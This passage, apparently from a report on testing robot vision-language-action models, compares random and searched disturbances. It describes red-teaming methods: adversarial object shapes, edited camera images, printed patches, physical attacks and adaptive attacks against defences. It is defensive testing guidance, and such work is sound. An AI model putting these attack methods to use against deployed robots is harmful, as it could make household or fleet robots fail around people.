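| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% |

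For light, the four models rank in the same order whether the changes are random or found by the program's search. For pictures, only the middle two change places. For rotation, π0.5 was the best of the four with random changes but the second worst when the program searched. Robustness to random changes is therefore some guide to which robot is better, but a poor one to how badly it can fail.

The search allowed any orientation, including a cup lying on its side, and would probably have found fewer failures with a stricter size limit. The orientations that caused failures were also quite specific. On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time near the settings the search had found, but only 18% of the time when Liu and colleagues spread the settings ten times as widely. A guest visiting for one evening would be unlikely to leave an object in one of these orientations by chance, but a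 resident might, and one robot in a large fleet might encounter one.

Evidence from training is also mixed. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) reports that robot models trained to resist some disturbances improved unevenly on others. Outside robotics, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that training against computed attacks can make a model handle ordinary variation less well, but also identifies exceptions. Ordinary noise does not reliably stop an attack either. *RedVLA* (2026), a study of physical attacks on robot models, reports that attacks succeeded on average 88.2% of the time with disturbed instructions and 85.5% with disturbed images.

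A tester therefore needs both trials with random changes, which estimate how often the robot will fail in daily use, and a search, which estimates how much a patient attacker could achieve. The tester should report the two failure rates separately, because their average would describe neither situation. The tester should also run new trials on the settings that the search finds, since the worst result in 500 runs may be partly due to chance.

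### Simulation for breadth, real robots for confirmation

A simulator can try 500 arrangements of a kitchen for every new software version, which nobody can do by hand, but it may get friction, glare or the bend of a cable wrong. Testers usually compromise by searching in simulation and repeating the worst cases on a real robot.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for object shapes that make a robot fail. (Red teaming means playing the attacker to find weaknesses.) The program moves a few points on an object's surface, holds others still and smooths the area between them. It then runs the robot's control model on the new shape in simulation and keeps the shapes that cause the most failures. Across 22 household objects, the worst shapes cut grasping success by 76% on average, and by 58% when the program could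 make only small changes.

The researchers then 3D-printed some of the shapes. A real arm plugged in a normal connector 90% of the time, but its success rate was 22.5% and 55% with two altered ones, in 40 trials each. The 95% interval for the lower figure is about 12% to 38%, so chance can't explain the drop. Grasping success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, in 20 trials per shape. A worn mould could alter an object's shape in this way by accident.

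A cheaper method needs neither a simulator nor new trials for each condition. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used an image generator to edit photos from a robot's cameras, for example to add a person or turn the table blue. Their software then measures how far each edited photo is from familiar ones in the control model's own internal representation, and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of flagged normal photos matched the robot's ordinary failure rate, about 35%. The predicted success rate for a new condition is then

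predicted success = 1 − share of flagged photos

They checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, across 12 conditions and two control models. On average, the predictions were off by 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made hardly any difference.

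Each condition had only about 20 real trials, so the measured rates were uncertain by roughly 20 points either way, and the predictions may be somewhat better or worse than they look. The method also can't detect anything a photo doesn't show. A cup full of sand looks like a cup full of coffee, so a tester has to let the robot lift it to see what happens. Edited photos are therefore useful for choosing which conditions to try first, but not for deciding that a robot passes.

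### Testing a defence a second time

Testing a repair takes a new search for failures as well as a rerun of the failed tests. Goel and colleagues retrained their control model on the two altered connectors, and the real arm's success rate rose from 22.5% to 90% with one and from 55% to 82.5% with the other. It remained good with the normal connector. But the altered connectors were the same ones used in the retraining, so a new search might find other shapes that still make the arm fail.

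The retest should also include attacks adapted to the defence. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against computed patches with such attacks and found that it did not protect against all attacks. In trials with printed patches, the defence raised a real arm's average success from 20.3% to 45.8%. Even with that improvement, the arm failed more than half the time, so it would not pass the household tests.

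Adapting an attack can be simple. If the manufacturer teaches the robot to ignore a note reading "cup", the tester should try "mug", different handwriting, and the word printed on the bottle itself. Keeping some scenes secret from the developers also helps, because they can't tune the robot to them. The tester also needs to repeat the undisturbed errand and the controls, because the repair may have made the robot worse at ordinary chores.
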